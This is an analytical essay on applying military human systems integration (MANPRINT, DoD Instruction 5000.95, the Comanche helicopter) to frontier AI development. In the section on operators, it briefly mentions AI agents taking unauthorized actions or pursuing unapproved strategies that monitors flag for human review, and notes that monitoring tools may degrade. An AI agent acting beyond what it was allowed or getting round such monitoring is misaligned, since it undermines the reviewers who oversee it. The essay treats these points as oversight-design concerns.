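# Mandated Human Factors Integration as a Requirement for Frontier AI Development

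## What human systems integration is and who operates a frontier AI system

Human systems integration (HSI) means planning a system's design to fit the people who will use, maintain and supervise it, throughout the system's life. HSI is the US military's term; the British call the same work human factors integration. For a new radar, it includes deciding how large the display should be, how many soldiers will operate it, what aptitudes they will have, how long the Army can train them and what they will do when the display is wrong. Specialists in these questions work alongside the engineers from the start, while the design can still change. A US defense department rule requires weapons programs to do this work. A newer question is whether the law should put a similar duty on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Answering it requires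 some understanding of what the work involves and who operates an AI model.

The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) officially defines human systems integration as a systems engineering and management effort that analyzes, designs and assesses requirements and resources across seven areas. Its two goals are total system performance, meaning what the machine and its crew achieve together, and a low total cost of ownership, which includes the crew's pay and training as well as the price of the hardware. Both goals rest on the formula "system = hardware + software + human". By that formula, a radar that detects every aircraft has a ten percent error rate if its crew misreads one blip in ten. The U.S. Army's *Experiencing HSI* (2023) defines the practice more briefly as "fitting the system to the Soldier". The *Human Systems Integration* page of the Department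 of War, as the defense department is now called, has the same definition and seven areas as the guidebook.

### The seven areas

Human factors engineering is design based on what people can see, remember, decide and do. It shapes controls, displays, alarms and written procedures. Military designers try to state its requirements as numbers. For example, they might require that the middle 90 percent of men and the middle 90 percent of women in the user population can fit and operate the equipment. They usually state mental demands as response times.

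The Department of Defense distinguishes manpower from personnel as "spaces" and "faces". Manpower concerns the number of posts needed to operate, repair and support a system, while personnel concerns the aptitudes, knowledge and experience of the people who fill them. To describe these people, a program writes a target audience description, a profile of whoever will hold the job when the equipment arrives, with details ranging from color vision to aptitude test scores. As far as possible, designers should not require abilities that this population lacks. Training, usually the first area raised when something goes wrong, covers how people acquire skills and keep them, since skills decay without practice.

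The other three areas protect the crew. Safety and occupational health deals with design features that could injure people or make them ill, such as noise, vibration, radiation or repetitive motion. Force protection and survivability deals with attack, including accidental attack by the crew's own side. Habitability covers living conditions on board, such as lighting, temperature, bunks, food and washing. Some organizations use a slightly different set of areas, according to SEBoK's *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in an online reference work on systems engineering. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, leaves habitability out of its list of the department's areas.

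The term includes "integration" because a gain in one area often creates a problem in another. If engineers automate a station and cut its crew from three to one, manpower falls, but the remaining operator may need higher aptitude and longer training, and has nobody to turn to when the automation fails. The Department of Defense therefore tells program managers who count on new software to reduce staffing to have an alternative design ready in case the software doesn't perform as expected.

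### A gear lever that reminders did not fix

Training has limits as a remedy for poor design, though it can look cheap because the machine stays the same. For example, Fiat Chrysler sold certain Dodge, Chrysler and Jeep models from model years 2012 to 2015 with an electronic gear lever that sprang back to the center after every shift. It looked like an ordinary lever, but its position no longer showed which gear the car was in, so the driver had to read a letter on the knob or dashboard. Some drivers did not read it, got out of a car they believed was in Park, and the car rolled. NHTSA (2016), the US car safety regulator, counted 686 complaints, 266 crashes and 68 injuries among about 812,000 vehicles, and knew of one death that might have had the same cause. In its own tests, NHTSA had found the lever unintuitive, with poor tactile and visual feedback.

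These cars already had a chime and a warning that came on if the driver's door opened while the car was out of Park. The stop button also would not shut off the engine unless the car was in Park, which the designers meant as a further hint. But the engine idled so quietly that some drivers pressed the button, assumed it had worked and got out with the engine running. In May 2016, before the repair was ready, the company mailed owners a letter and a reference card telling them to check for the "P" every time and set the parking brake. NHTSA gave no figure for how well the card worked, so the case does not prove that instruction was useless. But drivers who followed the card had to remember, on every trip, to make a check that an ordinary lever makes for them.

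The repair changed the software so that the car shifts itself into Park if the driver presses the stop button at or below 1.2 miles an hour, or unbuckles and opens the door with no foot on the brake. Newer models went back to a lever that stays where the driver puts it. A former head of the agency, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Government Gearshifts?* (2017), said that an intuitive control is better than one people must learn or get used to.

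### Task analysis, workload, situation awareness and automation bias

Specialists find faults of this kind before anything is built by using task analysis, a step-by-step account of what a person must notice, decide and do to complete a job. They list the functions the system has to perform, divide them among people, hardware and software, and break the human share into steps. With an old-fashioned lever and key, the driver brakes, pushes the lever, feels it stop and takes out the key, which comes out only if the car is in Park. With the spring-centered lever, the driver brakes, pushes, lets go, looks for a letter, reads it, presses a button and listens for whether the engine has stopped. The extra steps all depend on attention, and a driver in a hurry can skip all of them without feeling anything wrong. Analysts can also estimate the probability of error at each step, a method called human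 reliability analysis.

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person, and analysts often measure it as the time a task needs divided by the time available. A reviewer who receives 40 alerts an hour and needs three minutes to judge each one properly has 120 minutes of work every hour, a workload of 2. The reviewer must either leave half the alerts unread or give each one half the time it needs. Even if the average workload is below 1, the reviewer may fall behind when alerts come in bursts.

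Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in the surroundings and inside the system. The driver stepping out of the Jeep had lost it, even though the display showed the correct letter the whole time. Someone supervising six AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a browser) may know that all six report good progress but not that two of them are rewriting the same file. More information does not necessarily help. The Department of Defense warns that people who must combine data from many sources as events unfold can become overloaded and lose track.

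Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a claims officer reads a model's summary of a medical file, finds it fluent and plausible, and signs the refusal without opening the file. Automation bias often comes up in accounts of the Patriot missile's friendly-fire shootings in 2003. An observer can mistake it for excessive workload, because an officer with no time to check will also sign without checking. More staff will help the overworked officer but may do little for one who sees no reason to doubt the summary.

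### Three kinds of operator

The operators of a frontier AI model are harder to identify than those on a warship, where a particular sailor sits at a particular console. The model has no single console, and the people who run or supervise it fall into three groups with little in common.

Some operators of frontier AI systems work for the developer. AI companies use agents on their own projects, including AI research, and monitoring software sends staff certain alerts about the agents. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes how detecting worrying behavior can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review. The reviewer may be looking at an honest mistake, an unauthorized action or an agent pursuing a strategy nobody approved. The Institute adds that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood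 and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. Reviewers therefore cannot expect their monitoring tools to stay as informative as they were when installed, which a radar operator can normally expect of a display.

Others work for a deployer, a business or agency that uses another company's model. They are the nurses, loan officers and caseworkers who act on the model's output. The National Academies committee describes a system for spotting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers had to visit the clinics to discover the causes, which lay in the surroundings and working conditions. That system was far narrower than a frontier model, since it only read images, but developers of any model face the same difficulty because they do not see where people use it. The committee also found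 a successful case, in which developers of clinical tools consulted repeatedly with the staff who would use them and produced systems that worked.

The third group is the public, and the nearest parallel is the drivers with the confusing lever. Nobody selects chatbot users, supervises them or makes them read a manual. But a developer that runs its own app controls everything the user sees, and it often lacks that control when a deployer builds the screens.

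The Department of Defense designed its seven areas for soldiers, ships and aircraft, so applying them to these groups takes some judgment. The table shows one reasonable way to do it.

| Area | Developer's staff | Deployer's workers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human factors engineering | Applies: alert screens, means of stopping an agent | Applies: how the output and its limits appear | Applies, and carries most of the burden |
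| Manpower | Applies: reviewers per agent or per alert | Applies, but the deployer sets the numbers | Does not apply |
| Personnel | Applies: who is fit to supervise | Applies, but the deployer does the hiring | Only as a description of likely users |
| Training | Applies | Applies: the developer can supply material, the deployer must use it | Hardly applies; nobody can insist on it |
| Safety and occupational health | Narrowly: fatigue, strain, distressing material | Depends on the workplace | Applies to harm the product does its user |
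| Force protection and survivability | Only by analogy, as security against attackers | The same, outside military use | Does not apply |
| Habitability | Ordinary office conditions | Ordinary workplace conditions | Does not apply |

Habitability is the area that most clearly doesn't carry over to AI. Bunks and galleys matter on a submarine because the crew cannot go home, while AI reviewers can, and general employment law already covers their lighting and heating. Manpower is the easiest area to overlook, because software companies are not used to thinking of a product as having a crew. Yet the reviewer with 40 alerts an hour has a manpower problem that a better screen may only partly solve.

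The Department of Defense defines safety within HSI by harm to operators and maintainers and by damage to equipment or property. Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns people who never use the model. HSI helps them indirectly, through system performance, because they are safer if the person watching an agent can understand it and stop it in time. An AI rule that copied the military definition word for word would not state that link.

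### The buyer and the regulator

A defense department can insist on all this because it is the customer. *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, advises engineers to turn human abilities and limits into measurable requirements and to put the HSI work into the contract. Government engineers look for the results at successive design reviews, before the details are final, and testers have people typical of the equipment's future users try it. A supplier that falls short has, at least in principle, not met its contract.

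The department also controls the other half of the system, the operators, whom it recruits, trains and commands. If a console proves too demanding, the department can pay for a new display or a second crew member. Since it would pay for either, it has a reason to compare the costs.

A government that wants AI companies to do the same has neither advantage, because it does not buy most of what they build. In 2022, the National Academies committee attributed the rarity of HSI in AI work largely to the fact that most AI came out of research settings and non-military markets, where such methods are uncommon. A regulator can ban a product, demand documents, send inspectors or order a recall. But it cannot work with a supplier to design a screen for a crew it knows, and its rules have to apply to every developer. It also doesn't pay for a redesign or for the extra staff a bad design requires, so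 it has to make someone else weigh those costs against each other, as a buyer would naturally do.

Regulators and buyers also differ in when they step in. NHTSA opened its engineering analysis of the gear lever in February 2016, when the earliest of the cars had been on sale for several years and the company had long since heard complaints from customers. The agency's former head, in The Truth About Cars, called the system reactive because it has to wait until somebody gets hurt or killed. He named approval before sale as the alternative. That would let a regulator step in about as early as a buyer's final inspection does, but still after most of the design decisions, unless the rules also covered the development work.

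Buyers are giving up some of their influence over design. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced a "commercial first" policy of buying existing products in preference to custom designs, and Congress wrote the changes into law the following month, according to Blank (2025), a commentator on defense innovation. When a department buys a finished product, the makers have already settled the design. The department can still choose a competitor, add staff, lengthen the training or decline to buy. A frontier AI model is also a finished product, and an agency that licenses one is in much the same position as any other deployer, unless it is a big enough customer to ask for changes.

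## How the US defense requirement came about and what it demands

In January 1981 the US Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reported that troops could not properly operate, maintain or support many of their weapons. Its report, *Effectiveness of U.S. Forces Can Be Increased Through Improved Weapon System Design*, describes a tank hatch too small for a soldier in winter clothing, shovels that did not fit their carrying pouches, a handheld missile that startled the person firing it into missing, and an antitank weapon whose normal operator could not keep still long enough to guide it. GAO traced such faults to the earliest stage of design. Managers under pressure to deliver speed, range and firepower on time gave too little attention to spare parts, quality control and the people who would use the equipment.

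GAO also concluded that human error "may cause over 50 percent of all weapon system failures", but this figure is an informed guess. It came from interviews and two unidentified studies, one by the defense department and one by a contractor. The studies attributed 50 percent or more of the failures of major systems to human error, and GAO extended this to all weapon systems. The auditors admitted that existing failure records could not support an accurate estimate. Repair crews log broken parts, which are easy to report, but the mistakes that broke them often come to light later or not at all. The records therefore probably understated human error, but nobody could know by how much. The auditors also counted inadequate tools and support as types of human error, so the figure combines carelessness with poor equipment.

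The auditors had firmer evidence about testing because it came from the services' own test organizations. Testers could often study human performance only if they did not interfere with the rest of the trial. In early tests the operators were usually the contractor's technicians and engineers, who tended to be more skilled than the soldiers who would later use the equipment. Testers always checked whether people physically fit the equipment, but they paid little attention to fatigue, stress and workload. The department agreed with all of GAO's recommendations, which were better design standards, forecasts of recruits' skills five to ten years ahead, and human factors testing throughout development.

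### Four weapons traced back to their origins

General Maxwell Thurman, then the Army's deputy chief of staff for personnel, wanted to know at what point in a program these faults arose. At his request, researchers at the Army's behavioral science institute took four recent systems and worked backwards through the requirements, contracts and test records, a method Thurman called "reverse engineering". *Reverse Engineering* (Promisel, Hartel and colleagues, 1985) covered the Stinger shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, the Multiple Launch Rocket System, the Black Hawk helicopter, and the equipment for finding faults in the M1 tank.

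A Stinger gunner had to identify the aircraft, judge its range and raise the launcher by the right amount above the target. The researchers judged all three tasks especially or unnecessarily difficult. Nobody had assessed whether the weapon could make the last adjustment automatically, and a weight limit of 30 pounds discouraged designers from considering it. The Army wanted a portable weapon but never defined "portable". Many of its gunners scored in the lower categories of the Army's aptitude test and could not achieve the required probability of a kill. The Army had planned for teams of two and had not tested gunners working alone, a situation the researchers thought could be common.

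Scoring rules can hide failures that people cause, as they did in tests of the Black Hawk helicopter. The Army required an average of 4 hours between failures. In a 1979 field exercise, the helicopter averaged 3.32 hours if scorers left out failures that people had caused, as the rules allowed, and 2.32 hours if they counted them. Counting them also cut the average time between aborted missions from 29.68 hours to 17.65, against a requirement of 75. Promisel and colleagues concluded that the Black Hawk had met its hardware specifications when human failures were left out, which seems to conflict with their own figures, since 3.32 is also below 4. By 1984 the Army Safety Center had attributed half of all Black Hawk accidents to human error, especially crew error at night. The Army had never fully defined what night flying and very low flying would demand of a crew, and it had tested speed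 for low-level missions at 300 feet, which was too high to be realistic.

The Army wanted units with M1 tanks to detect and correct 90 percent of malfunctions themselves, but the portable test set was so unwieldy and hard to connect that it discouraged mechanics from using it. Of the mechanics who worked on the hull, 59 percent came from the lower aptitude categories, against 47 percent of soldiers across the Army. So the Army had given a demanding diagnostic job to people who, on average, scored below the crews whose tanks they repaired. For the rocket launcher, planners had underestimated the staff needed by only about 6 percent when the Army approved full production, but adding three people to the ammunition platoons, an increase of 8.5 percent, could make as many as 20 percent more resupply vehicles available.

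Promisel and colleagues traced most of this back to the concept stage. If planners described only the hardware they wanted, the contract specified only hardware, and the tests then measured only hardware. The weapon ended up with human factors problems and no good evidence of how serious they were. The study covered only four programs and did not compare them with one that had done the human factors work early, so it is much better evidence of how neglect happens than of how much harm it does.

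According to their report, the Army's development process already provided for human factors, manpower, personnel and training on paper, but managers had passed over them when money or time ran short. The researchers therefore recommended that officials approve a program's documents only after someone had checked that they covered these subjects, and that the Army monitor whether programs carried out the studies they had promised. The institute drafted model clauses for requests for proposals so that bidders would know what the Army expected.

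### MANPRINT and the spread to the whole department

In 1984, before the study appeared, General Richard Thompson, who commanded the Army Materiel Command, named the remedy MANPRINT, short for "manpower and personnel integration". According to a U.S. Army pamphlet, the aim was to give people the same weight as hardware and software in design. Thurman, by then the Army's vice chief of staff, set up a MANPRINT directorate in the personnel staff. The U.S. Army (2014) dates this to 1986, though another Army record gives 1987.

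Army Regulation 602-2 made the work compulsory within the Army. MANPRINT at first had six areas: manpower, personnel, training, human factors engineering, system safety and health hazards. The Army added a seventh, soldier survivability, on October 7, 1994, according to Zigler of the Army Research Laboratory. The regulation led to formal assessments of individual systems, and the Army also published guidance for panels judging how well competing bidders had dealt with MANPRINT. A contractor that ignored the soldier could therefore lose marks while the Army still had other bidders to choose from. Army officials later credited the program with large savings on systems such as the Comanche helicopter.

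The June 2001 edition of the regulation, the U.S. Army's *Manpower and Personnel Integration (MANPRINT) in the System Acquisition Process* (2001), still used the old name. The 2015 and 2022 editions have "Human Systems Integration," the Pentagon's term, in the title instead. According to the U.S. Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense took up the Army's idea in 1987 and renamed it. By 2015, the Defense Department's general instruction on buying weapons included a rule for all the services, in an enclosure on human systems integration.

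### One sentence of law

On January 28, 2008, Congress enacted section 231 of Public Law 110-181, whose original wording is preserved in the U.S. Code's *Defense Acquisition Workforce* (2013) chapter. It required the secretary of defense to coordinate and manage HSI activities across the department's acquisition programs and to name a senior official responsible for them within 60 days. That official had to coordinate the planning and execution of the work and recommend what resources it needed.

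The Department of Defense responded with a memorandum dated April 3, 2008, and a management plan. Under the *FY11 DoD HSI Management Plan*, a general plan covered the whole department and each service added its own as an annex. Two directors, one for mission assurance and one for human performance and training, chaired a joint steering committee.

Congress then amended section 231 on August 13, 2018 and again on December 20, 2019, reducing it to a single sentence in the U.S. Code's *Defense Acquisition Workforce* chapter. That sentence requires the secretary, acting through the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, to "coordinate and manage human systems integration activities" throughout the department's acquisition programs. The senior official, the deadline and the duty to recommend resources are gone. The 2019 amendment, section 902 of Public Law 116-92, changed a law that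 was already almost twelve years old, though people sometimes cite the amendment as the origin of the requirement.

The surviving sentence binds only the secretary. It assigns no specific task to program managers, the officials who answer for a weapon's cost, schedule and performance, and no duty to contractors. It also includes no measure of how well the secretary has coordinated. All the detail is in the department's own instructions, which it can rewrite without asking Congress.

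### The duties in Instruction 5000.95

The main instruction is DoD Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition*, which the department issued on April 1, 2022, and which replaced the enclosure. In September 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, still showed it in force with no changes, although the department had revised the parent instruction that April. The office of the under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for it, although Congress had named the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

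The program manager has the duty to act, and the program's engineers and HSI specialists do most of the work. The department's overall acquisition directive, as the Department of War quotes it, requires HSI planning to begin early in a program's life. The four Army systems showed why this matters, because the damage to them came at the concept stage.

The program needs an HSI management plan. The plan normally identifies which of the seven areas carry the most risk for the system, who will study them, and when the designers will get the results. A plan for the Stinger, for example, would have scheduled the work on superelevation before anyone fixed the weight limit.

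Task analysis comes next, and it has to cover maintainers as well as operators. For the M1, it would have started with a mechanic carrying the test set across a muddy field, finding the connector and reading the result, and then compared what those steps require with the abilities of the mechanics the Army actually had.

In error analysis, the team goes through the same steps and works out how a person could get each one wrong, how likely that is, and what would follow. It then tries to change the design to prevent the error or let the operator notice it and recover. If the only remedy left is a warning in the manual, the program has accepted the risk and should record that plainly.

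User testing checks these analyses against real people. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2023) is more explicit about this testing, calling for "frequent and iterative end user validation of features and usability" under defined operational conditions. Repeated trials matter because they give engineers a chance to fix the design, whereas testers who bring in soldiers once, at the end, can only discover that it is wrong.

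Automating the Stinger's superelevation might have added weight and made the weapon harder to carry, while leaving the task to the gunner meant longer training or stricter selection. The program is supposed to compare such options across the areas, including their cost over the system's whole life, and choose deliberately. Without that comparison, soldiers have to handle whatever tasks the hardware requirement didn't cover.

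The people who run and fund weapons programs also approve them. HSI specialists advise the program manager but have no veto. A more senior official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether the program may enter its next phase, weighing human factors against cost, schedule and technical performance.

### What happens if a program falls short

Instruction 5000.95 does not set minimum scores, such as requiring that 95 percent of trained operators can complete a critical task or that workload stays below a certain level. Programs can write such thresholds into their own requirements, and good ones do. The instruction also has no penalty for a manager who skips the analysis or a contractor who does it badly, and no provision that automatically stops a system from reaching the troops if users fail with it in trials.

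The department has stricter requirements than HSI. In its process for setting requirements, it reserved the label "key performance parameter" for features so important that missing the minimum puts the program under review. A briefing by the Department of Defense (2023) lists force protection and survivability among these parameters. It lists HSI lower down, under "other system attributes", though HSI's safety and protection areas feed into the force protection requirement. So a vehicle whose armor fell short of the minimum would trigger a program review, while one whose crew could not keep up with its displays might not.

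Instruction 5000.88 also lets the official who approves a program's systems engineering plan waive the requirement that the plan cover specialty engineering, which includes HSI. Promisel and colleagues recommended that officials withhold approval until somebody has checked the human side. That recommendation is only half adopted, because the official who can withhold approval can also waive the requirement.

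The requirement's largest source of flexibility is that programs must do HSI work "appropriate to the system's acquisition pathway", and the department has six pathways. A new fighter aircraft on the major capability pathway goes through formal reviews over many years, and at each one someone can ask for the task analysis. The urgent pathway aims to deliver equipment to soldiers within two years. The middle tier pathway allows up to five years for a prototype, and the software pathway relies on frequent releases. Business systems and services each have their own pathway.

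There are good reasons for this. An emergency purchase of jammers cannot wait for three years of studies, and a plan written for a destroyer would overwhelm a small software team. But the phrase does not specify how much work is appropriate, so in practice the people facing the deadline decide. Suppose a program on a fast pathway buys a tool that sorts drone video for analysts. One manager might watch twenty analysts use it under time pressure and rewrite the alert screen. Another might hold a demonstration, collect favorable comments and record that HSI was done. It would be hard to prove that the second manager had broken the rule.

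SAE's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) sets out what a supplier should do from design to disposal. Its numbered "shall" statements bind a supplier only if the contract includes them. The standard comes with guidance on tailoring the list to the acquisition pathway, so government staff can choose which statements to keep.

*HSI Contracting and Acquisition Language Analysis Across DoD, Military, and Industry Instructions*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, identifies inconsistent wording and unclear requirements on how and when programs must do HSI work. It concludes that the resulting freedom can lead to inadequate HSI or none at all. It recommends that the department put definite language in its top-level instructions, including what belongs in contracts. The thesis assesses the wording of the instructions and does not establish how many programs exploit the gaps.

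The requirement still has some force. It gives HSI specialists a reason to be involved and a document to cite, and a plan on file makes it easier for outsiders to see what a program promised and failed to do. Independent operational testers, whose office the Pentagon cut back in 2025, can report to Congress that crews struggled with a system, but they don't decide whether to field it.

### The British program and Ajax

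Britain's Ministry of Defence borrowed MANPRINT around 1990 and later renamed it human factors integration. The ministry has its own policy and a defence standard, 00-251, that project teams can write into contracts. These did not prevent problems with Ajax, a tracked armored vehicle built by General Dynamics, whose noise and vibration the ministry has linked to injuries among the soldiers testing it. In December 2021 the ministry reported that it had identified about 310 people who might have had harmful exposure. Most had returned to duty, but 17 were still receiving specialist care for their hearing. Some people with lasting restrictions had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax, so the vehicle may not account for every case. David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, reviewed the program that year and found a culture that did not treat safety as equal to cost and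 time. Trials had continued even though soldiers had raised concerns. In November 2025, within weeks of the ministry declaring the first vehicles ready for operations, about 30 soldiers reported symptoms of noise and vibration exposure during an exercise, and the Army stopped using Ajax while it investigated.

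## Comanche, Longbow Apache and Fox, the Army programs with reported savings

The Stinger and the Black Hawk show what can happen when a program neglects the people who will use its equipment. They don't show that studying those people early pays for itself. Harold Booher, a former director of the Army's MANPRINT office, set out to show this in a report for the Army Research Laboratory. Booher (1997), in *Human Factors Integration*, covered four programs: the Comanche and Longbow Apache helicopters, the Crusader howitzer, and the Fox, a vehicle that detects nuclear, biological and chemical contamination. He took his figures largely from earlier studies, which relied on the records of contractors and program offices. He had no cost figures for Crusader. For the other three he reported these returns:

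| Program | Savings claimed | Investment | Savings per dollar | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche | $3.29 billion | $74.9 million | $43.90 | 20 years |
| Longbow Apache | $268.8 million | $12.3 million | $21.80 | 20 years |
| Fox | $2 to 4 million | $60,000 | $33, using the lower figure | 1 year |

Nearly all of the reported savings are cost avoidance, an estimate of what the Army would not have to spend later. The Comanche figure is by far the largest, and the Defense Department canceled the Comanche before any unit received one.

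### Soldiers in the contract score

The Army began the Comanche program in 1983, under the name LHX, to replace its Vietnam-era light helicopters. Two teams competed to build it, Boeing with Sikorsky and McDonnell Douglas with Bell. In earlier contests the Army had spread the criteria about people across other headings, but this time it gave MANPRINT and training their own heading, worth 17.5 percent of the award. The same team of reviewers also judged reliability and logistics, worth another 17.5 percent. Together the two headings counted for 35 percent, the same as the technical design.

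If the Army simply added up weighted scores, a bidder that earned 60 points out of 100 for MANPRINT would fall 5.25 points behind a rival that earned 90, and would need a 15-point lead on technical design to catch up. The Army announced the weights when it asked for proposals, while bidders could still change their designs. The winner also had to commit to MANPRINT goals in the contract. Booher does not give the bidders' scores, so his report does not show whether MANPRINT decided the award to Boeing and Sikorsky in April 1991.

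The Army also sent soldiers to the contractors. Pilots and mechanics advised the bidders before the award, and a team then worked at the winner's plant, reporting neither to the program manager nor to the government's plant inspectors. Users would normally have been most involved about three and a half years later. In one case, the contractor and the Army agreed on a rotor change in 30 days, when approval would normally have taken 12 months. A warrant officer on the team said that an experienced sergeant who has changed electronics boxes in the field with a flashlight in his mouth knows whether an idea will work (Garamone, 1998, *Army's MANPRINT Puts Humans on Par With Technology*).

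Boeing and Sikorsky credited MANPRINT with 500 design improvements. The companies had promised results to the Army, and their count does not distinguish minor changes from major ones.

The improvement to the main rotor blade depended on the contractor's specialists as well as on the scoring. The team's first blade met the government's specification, but the contractor's MANPRINT and logistics staff warned that it would be hard to maintain and transport. The managers were still competing for the contract and were reluctant to spend effort that nobody required. The specialists persisted, and the team designed a modular blade that was easier to maintain and harder to install wrongly. The analysis, testing and new drawings took 395 hours, which Booher thought probably cost less than $50,000. A later calculation put the savings over the fleet's life at about $150 million, mainly from needing fewer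 and less skilled mechanics. The 395 hours cover only engineering, and Booher does not mention any difference in manufacturing cost.

An agency choosing between AI models for its own staff could use contract weighting to score the bids, but a regulator could not, because it doesn't receive bids.

### One pilot or two

The Army at first hoped that one person could fly the new helicopter and fight with it. Its analysts tested the idea in 1985, when they had no aircraft and could not try the planned equipment. *Light Helicopter Family Trade-Off Analysis* (Hickman, Armstrong and Clesk, 1985) describes how they reviewed 24 mission profiles, selected 29 segments, such as attacking a ground target, and split each into small tasks. They estimated how long each task took and how much it demanded of the pilot's sight, hearing, thinking and hand movements.

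In *Predicting Operator Workload During System Design*, Aldrich and Szabo describe how a slightly later version of the model calculates workload. Analysts rate each demand from 1 to 7. On the scale for sight, noticing that an image has appeared scores 1, scanning scores 3, following a moving object scores 5 and reading scores 7. A computer program lays the tasks out in time and, every half second, adds up the ratings for everything the pilot is doing at that moment. A total of 8 for any one kind of demand counts as an overload.

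A pilot who is following a target (5) while scanning for threats (3) has a total of 8 and is overloaded. If a second crew member does the scanning, the totals fall to 5 for one person and 3 for the other. If a machine scans and gives a spoken warning, the pilot's eyes are free, but the warning adds to the demand on hearing. The analysts ran the model for one-person and two-person crews, with and without automation. Booher counted the overloads, and Hickman and colleagues counted the mission segments with at least one overload.

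| | One pilot | Two crew |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 263 overloads; all 29 segments | 43 overloads; 15 segments |
| Full automation | 10 overloads; 2 segments | None |

Adding a second person removed 84 percent of the overloads, while automation removed 96 percent. Automation still left a single pilot with ten overloads, all during reconnaissance and attacks on ground targets, the jobs the Army wanted the helicopter for. The Army's draft requirement at the time left out some of the automation the analysts had assumed, so a lone pilot would probably have done worse than the table suggests. Hickman and colleagues advised using two seats until the technology matured and simulations showed that one pilot could cope.

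Booher credits the workload analysis with the decision to build a two-seat aircraft, but the 1985 study also gave other reasons. The Navy's two-seat A-6 had a lifetime accident rate of 1.52, against 2.66 for the single-seat A-7, though the study warned that the aircraft and their missions differed. New Army pilots left flight school about 75 percent ready and learned the rest beside an experienced pilot, which a single seat would rule out. In a simulator, a voice-controlled weapon sometimes failed to fire on command, which immediately raised the pilots' stress. The workload analysis agreed with this other evidence, so it is hard to say how much it contributed by itself.

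The two-seat version required more aircrew and 12 percent more maintenance support than a single-seat version. Planners accepted this and still expected a light infantry division to need 313 people for the new helicopter, down from 416, and the Army to need four maintenance specialties instead of 13. They also expected the units' workload to increase because the new aircraft would fly more.

Aldrich and Szabo, whose firm built the model, wrote that its predictions "have not been validated". They planned simulator experiments to check the ratings, the times, the order of the tasks and the threshold of 8. The broad ranking of the four options probably doesn't depend much on these details, because all four use the same ratings and the gaps are large. But a slightly higher threshold might have erased the gap between ten overloads and none, and with it the model's evidence against a single pilot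 with full automation.

The Comanche kept its two seats. *A Summary of Simulator Sickness Ratings for U.S. Army Aviation Engineering Simulators* (Hicks and Durbin, 2011) describes simulators with identical front and rear crew stations, from which either pilot could navigate, communicate and fire. The 1985 study had suggested a similar helicopter, one that a single person could operate but two would normally crew.

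### Buttons, connectors and access panels

In the OH-58D, an older scout helicopter, a crew reporting an enemy column needed 34 steps, most of them key presses. The Comanche crew needed five: open the map window, move the cursor to the target, select it, press "spot" and press "send". This comparison somewhat overstates the Comanche's advantage, because the 34 steps are a 17-step sequence done twice, the second time for the light wheeled vehicles in the same column, while Booher lists only one pass for the Comanche. If both crews had to send two reports, the comparison is 34 to 10. That is still a large cut, and it came from the kind of task analysis that the Stinger's designers never did. The step counts do not measure how long real crews took or how often they got the report wrong.

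The evidence for the T800 engine comes from working hardware. Allison and Garrett formed a partnership to build it in 1984. The Army's request for proposals ruled out any increase in the number or skill of the mechanics, so the engine had to fit their existing abilities, unlike the M1 tank's test set, which demanded more than its mechanics had been trained to do. The resulting engine needed no scheduled overhaul and no torque wrenches. Each of its 19 electrical connectors had its own pin arrangement, so a mechanic could not plug one into the wrong socket. According to the U.S. Army's *The MANPRINT Program*, mechanics in the field needed only six common hand tools, and the engine surpassed every Army requirement for reliability and ease of maintenance.

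It is hard to say which discipline deserves the credit for other features of the Comanche. More than half of its outer skin opened for maintenance, and some of the doors doubled as work platforms. This was possible because an internal box carried the structural loads. Booher says that MANPRINT's access requirements drove this design, but Sikorsky Archives' *Boeing Sikorsky RAH-66*, the manufacturer's history, gives several causes. The helicopter had to carry its weapons and wheels inside to hide from radar, and this, together with the demand for access panels, made an ordinary load-bearing skin inefficient. More than one discipline also favored the enclosed tail fan. Safety analysts rated it eight times safer than an ordinary tail rotor and won a protective shroud for the ground crew, despite the shroud's weight, but engineers already liked the fan for its efficiency in flight.

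### Inside the $3.29 billion

The Comanche estimate comes from a 1995 study by a consulting firm, based on five years of records kept by the contractor and the Army's program office. Manpower accounts for about $2.67 billion, or 81 percent, of the estimated savings. Personnel and training add $440 million, and safety adds $180 million. The consultants used an Army cost model to compare the Comanche with the two helicopters it would replace, the OH-58 and the AH-1, at the same number of flying hours.

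That comparison cannot isolate the effect of MANPRINT. Any helicopter designed in the late 1980s would have had newer engines, materials and electronics than one from the Vietnam era, and some of the savings would have come from those alone. The consultants would have needed to compare it with a second new helicopter, designed without MANPRINT. Booher acknowledges that they could not always separate MANPRINT's effect from that of the logistics and reliability work. He argues that all the savings fall in MANPRINT's own areas of manpower, personnel, training and safety, but the kind of cost avoided does not establish what caused the saving.

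The savings also depend on the Comanche meeting its requirements. The consultants took maintenance hours for the older aircraft from an Army regulation, but for the Comanche they used the program's own requirements. In 1987 the Army had required no more than 2.6 hours of direct maintenance per flight hour. GAO warned in 1992 that this appeared too low, since the Army had based it partly on simpler helicopters. According to GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* (1995), Army officials agreed in October 1994 that 2.6 was unrealistic and settled on 3.2, which would add about $800 million to operating and support costs over 20 years. Army analysts thought that even 3.2 carried medium to high risk and that 4.3 was safer. The target also excluded indirect work, which would take mechanics another 2.5 hours per flight hour.

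Booher does not say whether the $3.29 billion assumes 2.6 hours or 3.2. If it assumes 2.6, the Army's correction alone removes about a quarter of it. If the figure were 4.3 hours and costs rose in proportion, the added cost would be about $2.3 billion, or most of the manpower savings. In July 1998 Garamone still reported 2.6 hours beside the $3.29 billion, almost four years after the Army had abandoned the 2.6 figure. GAO did find that the program was on course to eliminate one of the Army's three levels of maintenance, which was important to the expected savings.

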